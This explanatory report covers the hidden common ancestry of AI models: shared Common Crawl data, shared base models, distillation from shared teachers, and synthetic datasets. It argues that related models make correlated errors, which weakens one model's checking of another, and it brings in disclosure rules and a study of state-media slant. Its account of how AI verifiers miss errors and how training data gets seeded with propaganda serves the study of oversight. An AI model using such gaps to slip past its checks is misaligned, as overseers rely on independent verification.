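# Hidden common ancestry of AI models: shared web data, shared teachers and synthetic data

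## How one AI model can descend from another

An AI model's ancestry consists of the text it learned from, any existing model its developer started from, and any other models whose answers it learned to imitate. Competing companies often draw on the same sources. They filter the same archive of web pages, build on the same downloadable model, or collect answers from the same leading chatbot. Some companies publish a full account of their sources, but many do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, found that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build most advanced models. Two products with different names and owners can therefore be closely related, and their buyers may have no way of telling.

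This becomes a practical problem when one model checks the work of another. Suppose a law firm has one company's model (the reporter) summarise contracts and buys a second company's model (the verifier) to look for mistakes in the summaries. The verifier is worth buying only if it tends to go wrong in different places from the reporter, and common ancestry is one reason it might not.

### Weights, pretraining and base models

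A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the model's simple processing units. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, in whichever direction would have improved the model's last output. Anyone who has the finished file of weights effectively has the model. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that this file is several terabytes for today's leading models, and that a thief who obtained it could run the model and build on it without paying for the research behind it.

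Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and has it predict each next piece. If the model doesn't give "Celsius" a high probability after "water boils at 100 degrees", the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise that probability. After weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the developer has a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but has not yet been trained for a particular task.

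Most of the text comes from a web corpus, a large collection of public web pages. The collection usually starts from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, and is then filtered for quality and duplicates. Olmo 3 is a useful example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes the training data along with the weights. It was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Most of them came from web pages, and some from academic papers.

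Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. For instance, a hospital supplier might train a general model further on radiological images. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so it adjusts what the model learned in pretraining rather than replacing it. Ai2 used about 45 billion tokens for all the post-training of Olmo 3, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. Hugging Face used 37.5 billion for the post-training of SmolLM3, a small open model, compared with 8 trillion for pretraining. These shares don't measure influence, since a few thousand well-chosen examples can change a model's manner a great deal. But whoever built the base model chose most of the text that a fine-tuned model has processed.

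Outsiders can fine-tune a downloadable model as easily as its original developer can. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), a study of language models and creativity, fine-tuned the seven-billion-weight version of Ai2's Olmo 3 on a mixture of about 2.15 million examples. The researchers recorded Olmo 3 as the new model's parent, but a company that took the same steps could give the result a different name.

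### Distillation and synthetic data

A model can also descend from another without containing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Google researchers introduced the technique under that name in 2015, for image and speech recognition, to transfer a large model's abilities to a small one. In the original form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities as well as its final answers. If a teacher completes "the capital of Australia is" with 90% on Canberra and 7% on Sydney, the student learns both figures, including the probability on the wrong city.

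A student model can learn from its teacher's internal probabilities, but companies that sell chatbots seldom release these in full. A looser form of distillation needs only the teacher's text. A developer sends the teacher questions and trains the student on the answers. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a study of distillation during pretraining, describes this as the main method in recent industrial models and notes that the teachers are sometimes models from other families. A teacher can also grade answers. For a model called Zephyr, strong teacher models wrote candidate answers and ranked them, and the ranking shaped the student's preferences.

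Synthetic data is training text written by a model instead of a person. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a developer gives a model a small amount of real material and has it generate a large pool of new text. It treats distillation as the special case where the generator is a stronger model whose abilities the developer wants to transfer. Synthetic data can also serve other purposes, and may consist of millions of school arithmetic problems or web pages reworded into cleaner prose. Developers can use it before the final stage of training. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's account of its own model, lists a middle stage of 100 billion tokens, of which 5.6 billion come from a single set of synthetic mathematics text and 22.4 billion from Common Crawl pages.

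A model can have several kinds of parent at once. For a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on those examples. Reuters described the work in an investigation that The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The resulting model started from Alibaba's weights and was trained on OpenAI's answers, so a buyer who knew only the base model would not know that it also descends from OpenAI's models.

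None of this is improper in itself. Toner told the senators that distillation is "not inherently nefarious" and gave the example of Google, which distils its larger Gemini models into the faster, cheaper Gemini Flash models. Academic researchers routinely distil commercial models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of extracting the abilities of its Claude models through fraudulent accounts, but even it calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". The disputes are about permission, which makes no difference to a verifier, because a student model is just as closely related to its teacher whether or not its developer had a licence to use the teacher's answers.

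### Four routes to a shared ancestor

A shared ancestor is a corpus, base model or teacher from which two models descend. Models from different companies can come to share an ancestor in four ways.

The most common source of shared ancestry is web data. Two companies with no contact may still pretrain on largely the same pages, because there is only one public web and most companies get it through the same archive. If those pages repeat a mistake, both models are trained on it many times. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on AI in software security, describes an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. The analysis found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable to attack and that the models made broadly the same errors. Ghanem attributes this to insecure code in the public collections on which all such models train. That is plausible, although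 some of this may only mean that writing safe C is hard.

Two companies can also start from the same base model. Each downloads the published weights, fine-tunes them on its own data and sells the result, perhaps one as a legal assistant and the other as a fact-checking service. Both products inherit the entire pretraining corpus, the base developer's filtering of it, and the same starting weights. In the extreme case, two vendors license the same finished model and differ only in the instructions and software they add.

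Two student models with the same teacher can differ in size and design and have separate web corpora, yet both learn from that teacher what a good answer looks like. If the teacher regularly gets a point of tax law wrong, each student's training data presents the error as the correct answer. Inspecting the students' weights for a common base model would find nothing, because they don't have one.

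Last, a synthetic dataset can carry a teacher's influence to developers who have never used the teacher. Someone might use a strong model to generate a million worked examples and publish them. Other teams then mix these into their training data, often after rewording or filtering them, and the name of the generating model can get lost. *Model Maps* (2026), which attempted to chart the ancestry of several well-documented models, traced question-and-answer pairs from TheoremQA, a small published test set, into the training of Nvidia's Nemotron 3, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and Ai2's Olmo 3. This shows how widely a single file can spread, but because TheoremQA is a test set, the example isn't evidence that a teacher's influence spread with it.

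A hypothetical example shows how the routes combine. The law firm's reporter is Heron, a model sold by the legal software company Northgate. Northgate made Heron by fine-tuning Basalt, a base model with published weights. In the last stage of Basalt's pretraining, its developer used several billion tokens of explanations it had bought, which were generated by Marl, a large commercial chatbot. The law firm's verifier is Tern, from Northgate's rival Calloway. Calloway pretrained Tern from scratch, but added Lantern, a free dataset of a million questions and answers on commercial law. The university group behind Lantern had produced the answers by prompting Marl.

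Heron's parent is Basalt, whose parent is Marl. Tern's parent on one side is Lantern, whose parent is also Marl, so the reporter and the verifier share a grandparent. Northgate's documentation truthfully names Basalt and Calloway's truthfully names Lantern, but a buyer comparing the two documents would find no name in common. If Marl's answers consistently gave the notice period under some statute as 30 days when it is 60, Heron may write 30 in a summary, and Tern may not flag the error. This is only a possibility, since Calloway's other data might contain the right figure often enough to outweigh the wrong one.

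### What shared errors do to a check

Buyers and standards bodies commonly rely on a different supplier for a second opinion. IEEE 1012, the engineering standard for independent software verification, calls for technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Ghanem objects that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same model, fine-tune the same base model or train on the same public corpus. Tieman and Markou (2026) argue similarly in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that a second reviewer with the same weaknesses as the first adds no extra protection.

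A short calculation shows how much can be lost. Let the reporter and the verifier each fail on a share p of items. If their failures had nothing to do with each other, both would fail on the same item with probability p × p, or p². The error correlation r measures how far the real figure exceeds that, on a scale from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always together). The most that two models with equal error rates can overlap is p, when every failure of one is a failure of the other, so the largest possible excess over chance is p − p², which is p(1−p). The correlation is the fraction of that excess which actually occurs, and so:

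chance that both fail = p² + r·p(1−p)

Suppose the reporter and the verifier each get 10% of a thousand questions wrong (p = 0.10), so the reporter makes 100 errors. If their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), both fail on 1% of the questions, or 10, and the verifier catches the reporter's other 90 errors. At r = 0.39, both fail on 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09, or about 4.5%, of the questions, and the verifier catches only about 55% of the reporter's errors. At r = 1 it catches none. When the two error rates are equal, the verifier catches a share (1−p)(1−r) of the reporter's errors, so at r = 0.39 that share stays below 61% however small p becomes. A verifier that is much more accurate than the reporter does better. If it fails on only 1% of questions and the reporter on 10%, they fail together on at most 1%, so the verifier catches at least 90% of the reporter's errors.

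The value 0.39 is close to the average that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured between pairs of nine models from seven families on a test of logical inference. Those models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, so the 10% in the example is only an illustration. In the formula, a verifier "fails" if it lets a wrong answer pass, or would do so if given one. This leaves out cases where the verifier rejects a right answer. It also doesn't cover a verifier that works out its own answer, makes a different mistake from the reporter, and raises the alarm because the two answers disagree. Ghanem's version allows the two error rates to differ. The chance that an error gets through is then the product of the two rates plus the covariance of the failures, which equals r·p(1−p) when the rates are equal.

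Models with no common ancestor still tend to fail on the same questions, because some questions are hard for everybody. Software engineers saw this in programs written by people long before language models existed. In an experiment that Ghanem recounts, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to one specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Common ancestry can add joint failures on questions that are not especially hard, where an unrelated verifier would have noticed the mistake.

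An ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the problem, because the verifier's error rate in the example is 10% whether r is 0 or 0.39. Ghanem's *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a mathematical treatment of verifiers in series, argues that a verifier can be very good at catching random errors but poor at catching those of the model it is checking, so any measurement has to use that model's mistakes. It proposes dividing the verifier's miss rate on that model's errors by its miss rate on errors from other sources. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. With p at 0.10 and r at 0.39, the ratio is about 4.5.

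## Web corpora that many models share: what the data records show

Public records cover web data more fully than any other kind of shared ancestor. They leave little doubt that most large models learned from the same archive, Common Crawl. They show much less about how much text any two models have in common, which is what a buyer choosing a verifier needs to know.

### From the crawl to the training set

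Common Crawl has been saving web pages since 2008 and makes them available for free. Its archive holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). English usually accounts for nearly half of a month's pages, and the most frequent domains include Blogspot, Wikipedia, eBay and the European Union's website. The archive is missing most of the web, including pages behind a login, which leaves out a lot of social media. Common Crawl's main crawl engineer said it was "absolutely not true" that the archive contains the entire web, as quoted in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation. Developers who rely on Common Crawl therefore have the same pages and the same gaps in their data.

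Developers process the raw crawl files before training on them. The crawler saves whatever a web server sends back, including the page's code, menus and cookie notice, so a developer first runs software that tries to keep only the main text. A small program then guesses each page's language, and the developer drops pages in languages the model does not need. Next, the developer filters the pages for quality. The filter may use simple rules, such as a minimum length, or a classifier that scores each page by its resemblance to text the developer considers good. The developer also removes duplicates, because the same news agency report can appear on hundreds of sites and a model trained on hundreds of copies tends to memorise it. Finally, the developer mixes the web text with code, books or scientific papers in chosen proportions. ZeroEntropy's *Common Crawl*, a software vendor's guide, estimates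 that only 5% to 10% of the bytes in a monthly crawl survive as usable English text.

How much training text two models share depends largely on these filters. Suppose the archive contains 100 trillion tokens, roughly the estimate in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, and two developers each keep 5 trillion. If they picked pages at random, about 5% of one developer's text would also be in the other's. If both first narrowed the archive to the same 10 trillion tokens and then picked at random, the overlap would be about 50%. If they used identical rules and the same monthly crawls, the overlap would be almost complete.

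### Developers who reuse the same filters

Developers borrow each other's filtering rules and often each other's finished corpora. Google built C4, an 800-gigabyte corpus, from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl. Its researchers kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. They also dropped very short pages and any page containing a word from a public list of obscene terms. Such a list also removes some medical and sex-education pages, so every model trained on C4 had less of that material in its training data. Google later applied a similar process to other languages, and other researchers combined the result with a second set of Common Crawl pages to make CulturaX, a multilingual corpus.

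The Pile, which the volunteer research group EleutherAI released in December 2020, is more varied. It combines 22 sources, including papers, books and computer code. Filtered Common Crawl pages make up about 18% of it. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) lists twelve commonly used corpora, including the Pile, and gives Common Crawl as the direct source of four: C4, CC-Stories-R, CC-News and RealNews. All four date from 2019.

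Hugging Face released FineWeb in 2024. It contains about 15 trillion tokens of English text from 96 web crawls, filtered with most of C4's quality rules and with rules DeepMind had devised for its Gopher model. To make a smaller version, FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 grade several hundred thousand pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on those grades to select pages from the whole corpus. Anyone who pretrains on FineWeb-Edu is therefore using human-written pages that a Meta model indirectly chose. Developers who use FineWeb-Edu share this link to Llama, which is weaker than training on Llama's own answers and easy to overlook in a list of datasets.

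*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open model whose developers went beyond the usual filtering rules and added filters for Russian-language pages to remove state propaganda. They did so partly because of a network of more than 190 websites that the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. Investigators later found that the network had published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data rather than to reach human readers. The usual rules on length and repetition do not specifically target such articles.

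### How many models use Common Crawl

For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl files and added digitised books. *Common Corpus* (2025) judges that nearly all language models since have followed the same basic procedure, but it gives no tally. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, calls Common Crawl a "foundational building block" for language models. His Mozilla study surveyed models from 2019 to 2023, and the data company Massive reports in *What Is Common Crawl?* that a majority of them had trained on Common Crawl. The true proportion may be higher, because the survey could count only models whose developers describe their data. Massive also puts Common Crawl's share of GPT-3's training tokens at more than 80%.

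The most recent evidence comes from the summaries of training data that EU law now requires. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), it reports that most providers name Common Crawl, but it gives no exact count. Most also leave out which monthly crawls they used, so an outsider can't look up the pages.

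OpenAI names Common Crawl in its summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also names it, along with datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face. A buyer who uses Claude Opus 5 to check reports from GPT-6 Astra therefore has a verifier that comes from a different company but shares at least one documented data source with the model it checks. Neither developer gives the proportion of its text that came from Common Crawl.

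### A full record: Olmo 3

A complete record makes a more precise comparison possible. Ai2 divides the 5.93 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3 among six sources.

| Source | Tokens | Share | Origin of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | Web pages that Ai2 filtered itself |
| Scientific PDFs | 805 billion | 13.6% | Academic documents that Ai2 converted to text |
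| Stack-Edu | 409 billion | 6.9% | Public computer code, selected by Hugging Face |
| FineMath | 152 billion | 2.6% | Mathematical pages that Hugging Face picked out of Common Crawl |
| Research preprints | 51 billion | 0.9% | Papers that researchers posted before publication |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5 billion | 0.04% | Encyclopaedia articles and textbooks |

The model depends on Common Crawl more than the first line shows. Including FineMath, which also comes from Common Crawl, brings the total to nearly 79%. Wikipedia's true share is also probably well above the listed 0.04%, because Wikipedia is one of the most frequent domains in Common Crawl and many other sites copy its articles, though duplicate removal will have cut some of the copies.

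Hugging Face chose the contents of both Stack-Edu and FineMath and also trained its own SmolLM models on FineMath. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 therefore share the FineMath file as well as a general source. Anyone can download FineMath, pick a mathematical error from one of its pages and ask both models about that error. None of the six sources is a synthetic dataset, although recent web pages include some text that chatbots wrote.

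Models can be pretrained on other text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of public-domain or openly licensed text and two models, both named Comma, trained on it. The collection still includes some Common Crawl pages, those with a Creative Commons licence. A Comma model would share far less training text with GPT-6 Astra than Olmo 3 probably does. But a verifier also has to be good enough to spot mistakes, and both Comma models are small.

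### A political slant in several companies' models

The records above show that models share text, but not that the text gives them the same faults. The best evidence on that point comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six studies in *Nature*. The studies examined whether news that the Chinese state writes or selects ends up in training data, and whether it changes what models say about China's government.

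The study started with text that could be traced to the state: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the thought of Xi Jinping. It then searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX for long passages that matched this text. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) had matches, around 41 times as many documents as CulturaX takes from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the matching share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official domains would have missed most of them.

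OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their corpora, so Waight and colleagues tested their models indirectly. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of the state-coordinated articles, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it supplied the rest. The models, which dated from 2023 and 2024, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of CulturaX in general. Messing, a co-author, has since repeated the test on newer models and found substantially higher rates.

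To test whether such text could cause a slant, the team further trained Meta's Llama 2, a model with published weights and little Chinese in its training data, on Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and random Chinese pages from CulturaX had smaller effects. After 64,000 scripted articles, its answer on whether China is an autocracy changed from yes to no.

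The team then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each prompt was in, and judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of cases. On questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%. With a language model as judge, the figures for the political questions were 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Models from two rival companies therefore slant the same way.

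Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. The models tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and people in such countries may write differently about their governments for reasons other than press restrictions.

The evidence is weakest on the step from open corpora to commercial models. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their training of Llama 2 resembles what the companies do. The phrase test indicates that OpenAI and Anthropic trained on the state's wording, but each could have collected it with its own crawler instead of through Common Crawl. This hardly matters to a verifier, since the text is the same either way. A more serious limit is that the team compared each model's Chinese answers with its own English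 ones. The results suggest a shared slant but don't include an error correlation between the two companies' models. Still, if GPT-4o wrote a Chinese-language report on a Party congress, a buyer would have reason to doubt that Claude Opus, also prompted in Chinese, would object to a flattering account.

State media from countries other than China also appear in shared web data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million articles by known state media, in 114 languages, from FineWeb's collections. In most languages with plenty of online text, other pages dilute this material. In Uyghur, state media supply up to 17.8% of the web data, and different developers who want their models to handle Uyghur have few other pages to choose from.

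### What developers now have to publish

Until recently, publishing details of a model's training data was voluntary. The EU's AI Act now requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

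The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what model providers must disclose about their training data. For web data, a provider must name and link every "large" public dataset, meaning one that exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. If the provider ran its own crawler, it must name the crawler, give the dates, and list the top 10% of domains by content taken. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For synthetic data, a provider must name any model on the market whose outputs it trained on, including through distillation, and must give some information about other models it used. The notice mentions distillation as something the public may want to know about.

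The EU AI Act doesn't require providers to publish the proportions of their training mix, only which of three size bands it falls into. Maynard compares eleven models' summaries in the blog post *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* and points out that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the tiny SmolLM3 are both in the top band, above 10 trillion tokens. The summary's synthetic-data section excludes the use of AI models to clean or enrich data, so a provider could probably use a corpus like FineWeb-Edu without mentioning Llama 3 there.

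The 3% threshold creates a larger gap, as the law firm's two models, Heron and Tern, illustrate. Northgate must name Basalt as the model it modified if its changes were large enough to make it a provider in its own right. Basalt's developer must name Marl if its supplier generated the explanations on its behalf. With both documents, a buyer can trace Heron back to Marl. Tern's maker, Calloway, used Lantern, a free dataset of a million questions and answers. At 300 tokens each, Lantern has 300 million tokens, far below the 150 billion that make up 3% of a five-trillion-token public corpus, so Calloway can describe it in general terms without naming it. Lantern doesn't belong in the synthetic-data section either, because it is a public dataset. Calloway could complete the form correctly without naming Lantern or Marl, and the buyer would not discover that Heron and Tern share Marl as a grandparent.

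Few developers complied early on. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five documents against 242 criteria, and the one for the Swiss model Apertus scored highest. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had trained on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

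By the autumn, providers had published many more summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but have none. Pleias, a French developer of openly licensed models, and Apertus have the highest grades. The summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta received C+ or lower for both transparency and usefulness. The grades measure how well a provider completed the form, not whether its answers are true, and no outside body routinely checks the answers against the data.

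The missing answers are often the ones a buyer would need to compare two models. As of August, the lab had found no provider that listed the sites it crawled. Google's summary for Gemma 4 describes the domains as public websites in the educational, government, legal and research sectors. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, also gives kinds of site, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services. OpenAI is more specific about synthetic data. It says it used its own GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, as well as "specialized internal and third-party models" that it doesn't name. A buyer can't rule out from the summary that one of the third-party models came from Anthropic or Google, which would directly link GPT-6 Astra to a likely verifier.

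California's AB 2013 is broader than the EU's rules in some ways and weaker in others. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems offered to Californians and released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, so it reaches back further than the EU's rules. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets that includes the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the collection period, and any cleaning or processing. They must also disclose whether they used synthetic data, but answering yes is enough. They may explain why they used it, and they don't have to name the model that generated it.

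## Base models and teacher models that recur in published recipes

Some developers name their models' parents even where no law requires it. People who upload a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, can link it to the model they started from, and research teams often name the chatbot that wrote their training data. Among language models, Alibaba's Qwen models have the most declared descendants, well ahead of Google's and Meta's. The models most often named as teachers are OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen.

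### Declared parents on Hugging Face

Each model's page on Hugging Face has tags, one of which names the base model and records what the uploader did to it. The uploader may have fine-tuned it, made a quantised copy (which stores the same weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware), made an adapter (a small file of extra weights applied on top of the base model), or merged its weights with those of other models. Researchers can follow these tags from child to parent and assemble family trees.

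Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped family trees among the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct descendants, but 13 are quantised copies, and only two of the 18 have descendants of their own. The model with the most direct descendants on the site was an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, so figures for all of Hugging Face are a poor guide to language models.

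The trees also show how information about ancestry gets lost. On average, a parent's model card, the document describing the model, was about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of descendants had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". In 15% of roughly 320,000 parent-child pairs, the child had a different licence from its parent, usually a looser one, so a buyer can't infer a model's base from its licence. Models with no declared relatives were also far more likely to have no card, which suggests that some of them have parents their uploaders never recorded.

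*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers only language models. It tracks about 1,500 released since ChatGPT and counts a new model as a derivative if its tag points to one of them. It excludes models with five or fewer downloads and copies merely converted to run on a personal computer. Qwen's share of each month's new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%.

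Hugging Face's own totals are larger because they include more kinds of copy. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March, and more than 200,000 if it included every model that mentions Qwen in its tags. Its August report, quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, lists 151,448 Qwen derivatives, which is 2.6 times Meta's total, and 82,506 for Google. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in a statement to Fortune (2026). The higher counts probably include many near-duplicates. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that 99.41% of quantised models on the site had no descendants. People mostly use quantised models to run an existing model at lower cost, and a quantised copy of a model would be a very poor choice for verifying that model's reports.

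Because of this concentration, a buyer who uses two vendors could get models built on the same base family. If each vendor picks a base model independently, with probabilities equal to the February 2026 shares, the chance that both pick Qwen is roughly 0.69 × 0.69, or about 48%. Lambert and Brand describe a steadier pattern from May 2025 to March 2026, with Qwen at 40% or more and Meta and Google at about 10% each. With Qwen at 40%, the chance that both vendors pick the same one of these three families is still about 18%.

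That calculation treats all Qwen models as one, but Alibaba has released more than 460, ranging from models small enough for a phone to very large ones. Two vendors that choose different generations or sizes start from different weights, though Alibaba probably trained them on much of the same text. Uploads also don't represent the market. According to Tencent Technology's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Hugging Face's August report, 85.6% of the models on the site had fewer than 200 total downloads. Many are student projects and experiments. The derivative counts also miss any model that a company fine-tunes from Qwen on its own servers and sells access to through a website.

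Other evidence still suggests that the preference for Qwen extends beyond hobbyists. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among 2026 scientific papers that used a single model family, 22.0% used Qwen and 8.6% used Llama. Tencent Technology reports that most American open models with more than 100 billion weights released between January and July 2026 were fine-tuned, quantised, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large were among the exceptions. Some of these releases are only technical conversions, and the chipmaker AMD uploaded many of them, so the finding doesn't mean that most American AI products are built on Chinese models.

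### How a developer makes a synthetic dataset

The base-model tag records where a model's weights came from, but not which model wrote its training data. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre and colleagues likewise told annotators to count a model as derived if it takes another model's weights, but not if it only copies the design or code. A student that learned everything from a teacher's answers would count as unrelated. Full accounts of training data are rare even among open models. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none gave the complete data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. To find a model's teachers, an outsider usually has to read its developer's technical papers.

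Those papers describe a process that starts with seed prompts, the questions or tasks the developer wants the student to handle. The prompts may come from exams, forums or logs of user requests, and the developer can ask a model to write variations if more are needed. The developer sends each prompt to the teacher, often several times, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently. Researchers at Xidian University in China, for instance, collected eight answers to every question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand.

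The developer then filters the answers. It can compare mathematical answers with known results and run code to test programming answers. Otherwise, it may have another model score the answers or keep only those that the teacher gives consistently, as a team at Guizhou Minzu University did with GPT-3.5. The developer then fine-tunes the student on the questions and remaining answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite*, that the attraction is that a team pays once for an American model's answer to a difficult question and can train on it repeatedly.

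The choice of filter affects which errors the student inherits. Suppose Marl, the chatbot that wrote the answers in the Lantern dataset, is asked for a notice period eight times and gives the wrong answer, 30 days, seven times and the right one, 60 days, once. A filter that keeps the majority answer will delete the correct answer and keep the mistake. Such a filter removes a teacher's occasional errors but keeps its consistent ones, which every student of that teacher is likely to learn. Checking against known results would catch both kinds, but law, history and policy have few questions with answers that a program can check. Even in mathematics, such a check usually covers only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right number can get through.

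### DeepSeek-R1 and its six students

Six models from the Chinese company DeepSeek are among the clearest examples of models that have both a base model and a teacher model. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. R1 has 671 billion weights, too many for most users' hardware, so DeepSeek also released the six smaller models, which have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. It built them from four Qwen models and two Llama models, without using any of R1's weights, by fine-tuning each on about 800,000 examples, most of them problems that R1 had worked through.

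According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, the company made the examples by having R1 attempt each question with a checkable answer several times and keeping only the correct attempts. It also discarded traces that were hard to read, including those that switched between languages. A comparison in the same paper shows why distillation is so popular. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-weight Qwen model by trial and error, rewarding it for right answers without giving it a teacher's examples, and this model solved 47.0% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest. The version that learned from R1's traces solved 72.6%.

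The student models are named after both their teacher and their base model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B started from Alibaba's weights and was trained on DeepSeek's reasoning traces, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B started from Meta's weights and was trained on the same traces. A buyer who looked only at the weights might choose the Llama version to check the Qwen version, because their base models come from competing companies in different countries, even though both learned to reason from the same examples.

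The Qwen version is also related to any model that another company fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-32B, even if that company has never used R1. A family tree based on weights would show only these relatives.

### Teachers that recur in open models

Three open models from American developers show how often the same teachers appear. Hugging Face, Ai2 and Nvidia each pretrained their own base model and published enough about its later training to identify at least some of the teachers.

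| Model | Developer | Teachers it names or whose datasets it used | What the teachers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B (Alibaba), DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning traces, and the preferred answers in pairs of better and worse ones |
| Olmo 3 Think | Ai2 | QwQ-32B (Alibaba), DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning traces for mathematics, science and code |
| Nemotron Nano 2 | Nvidia | DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, Nvidia's own Nemotron-4 | Reasoning traces |

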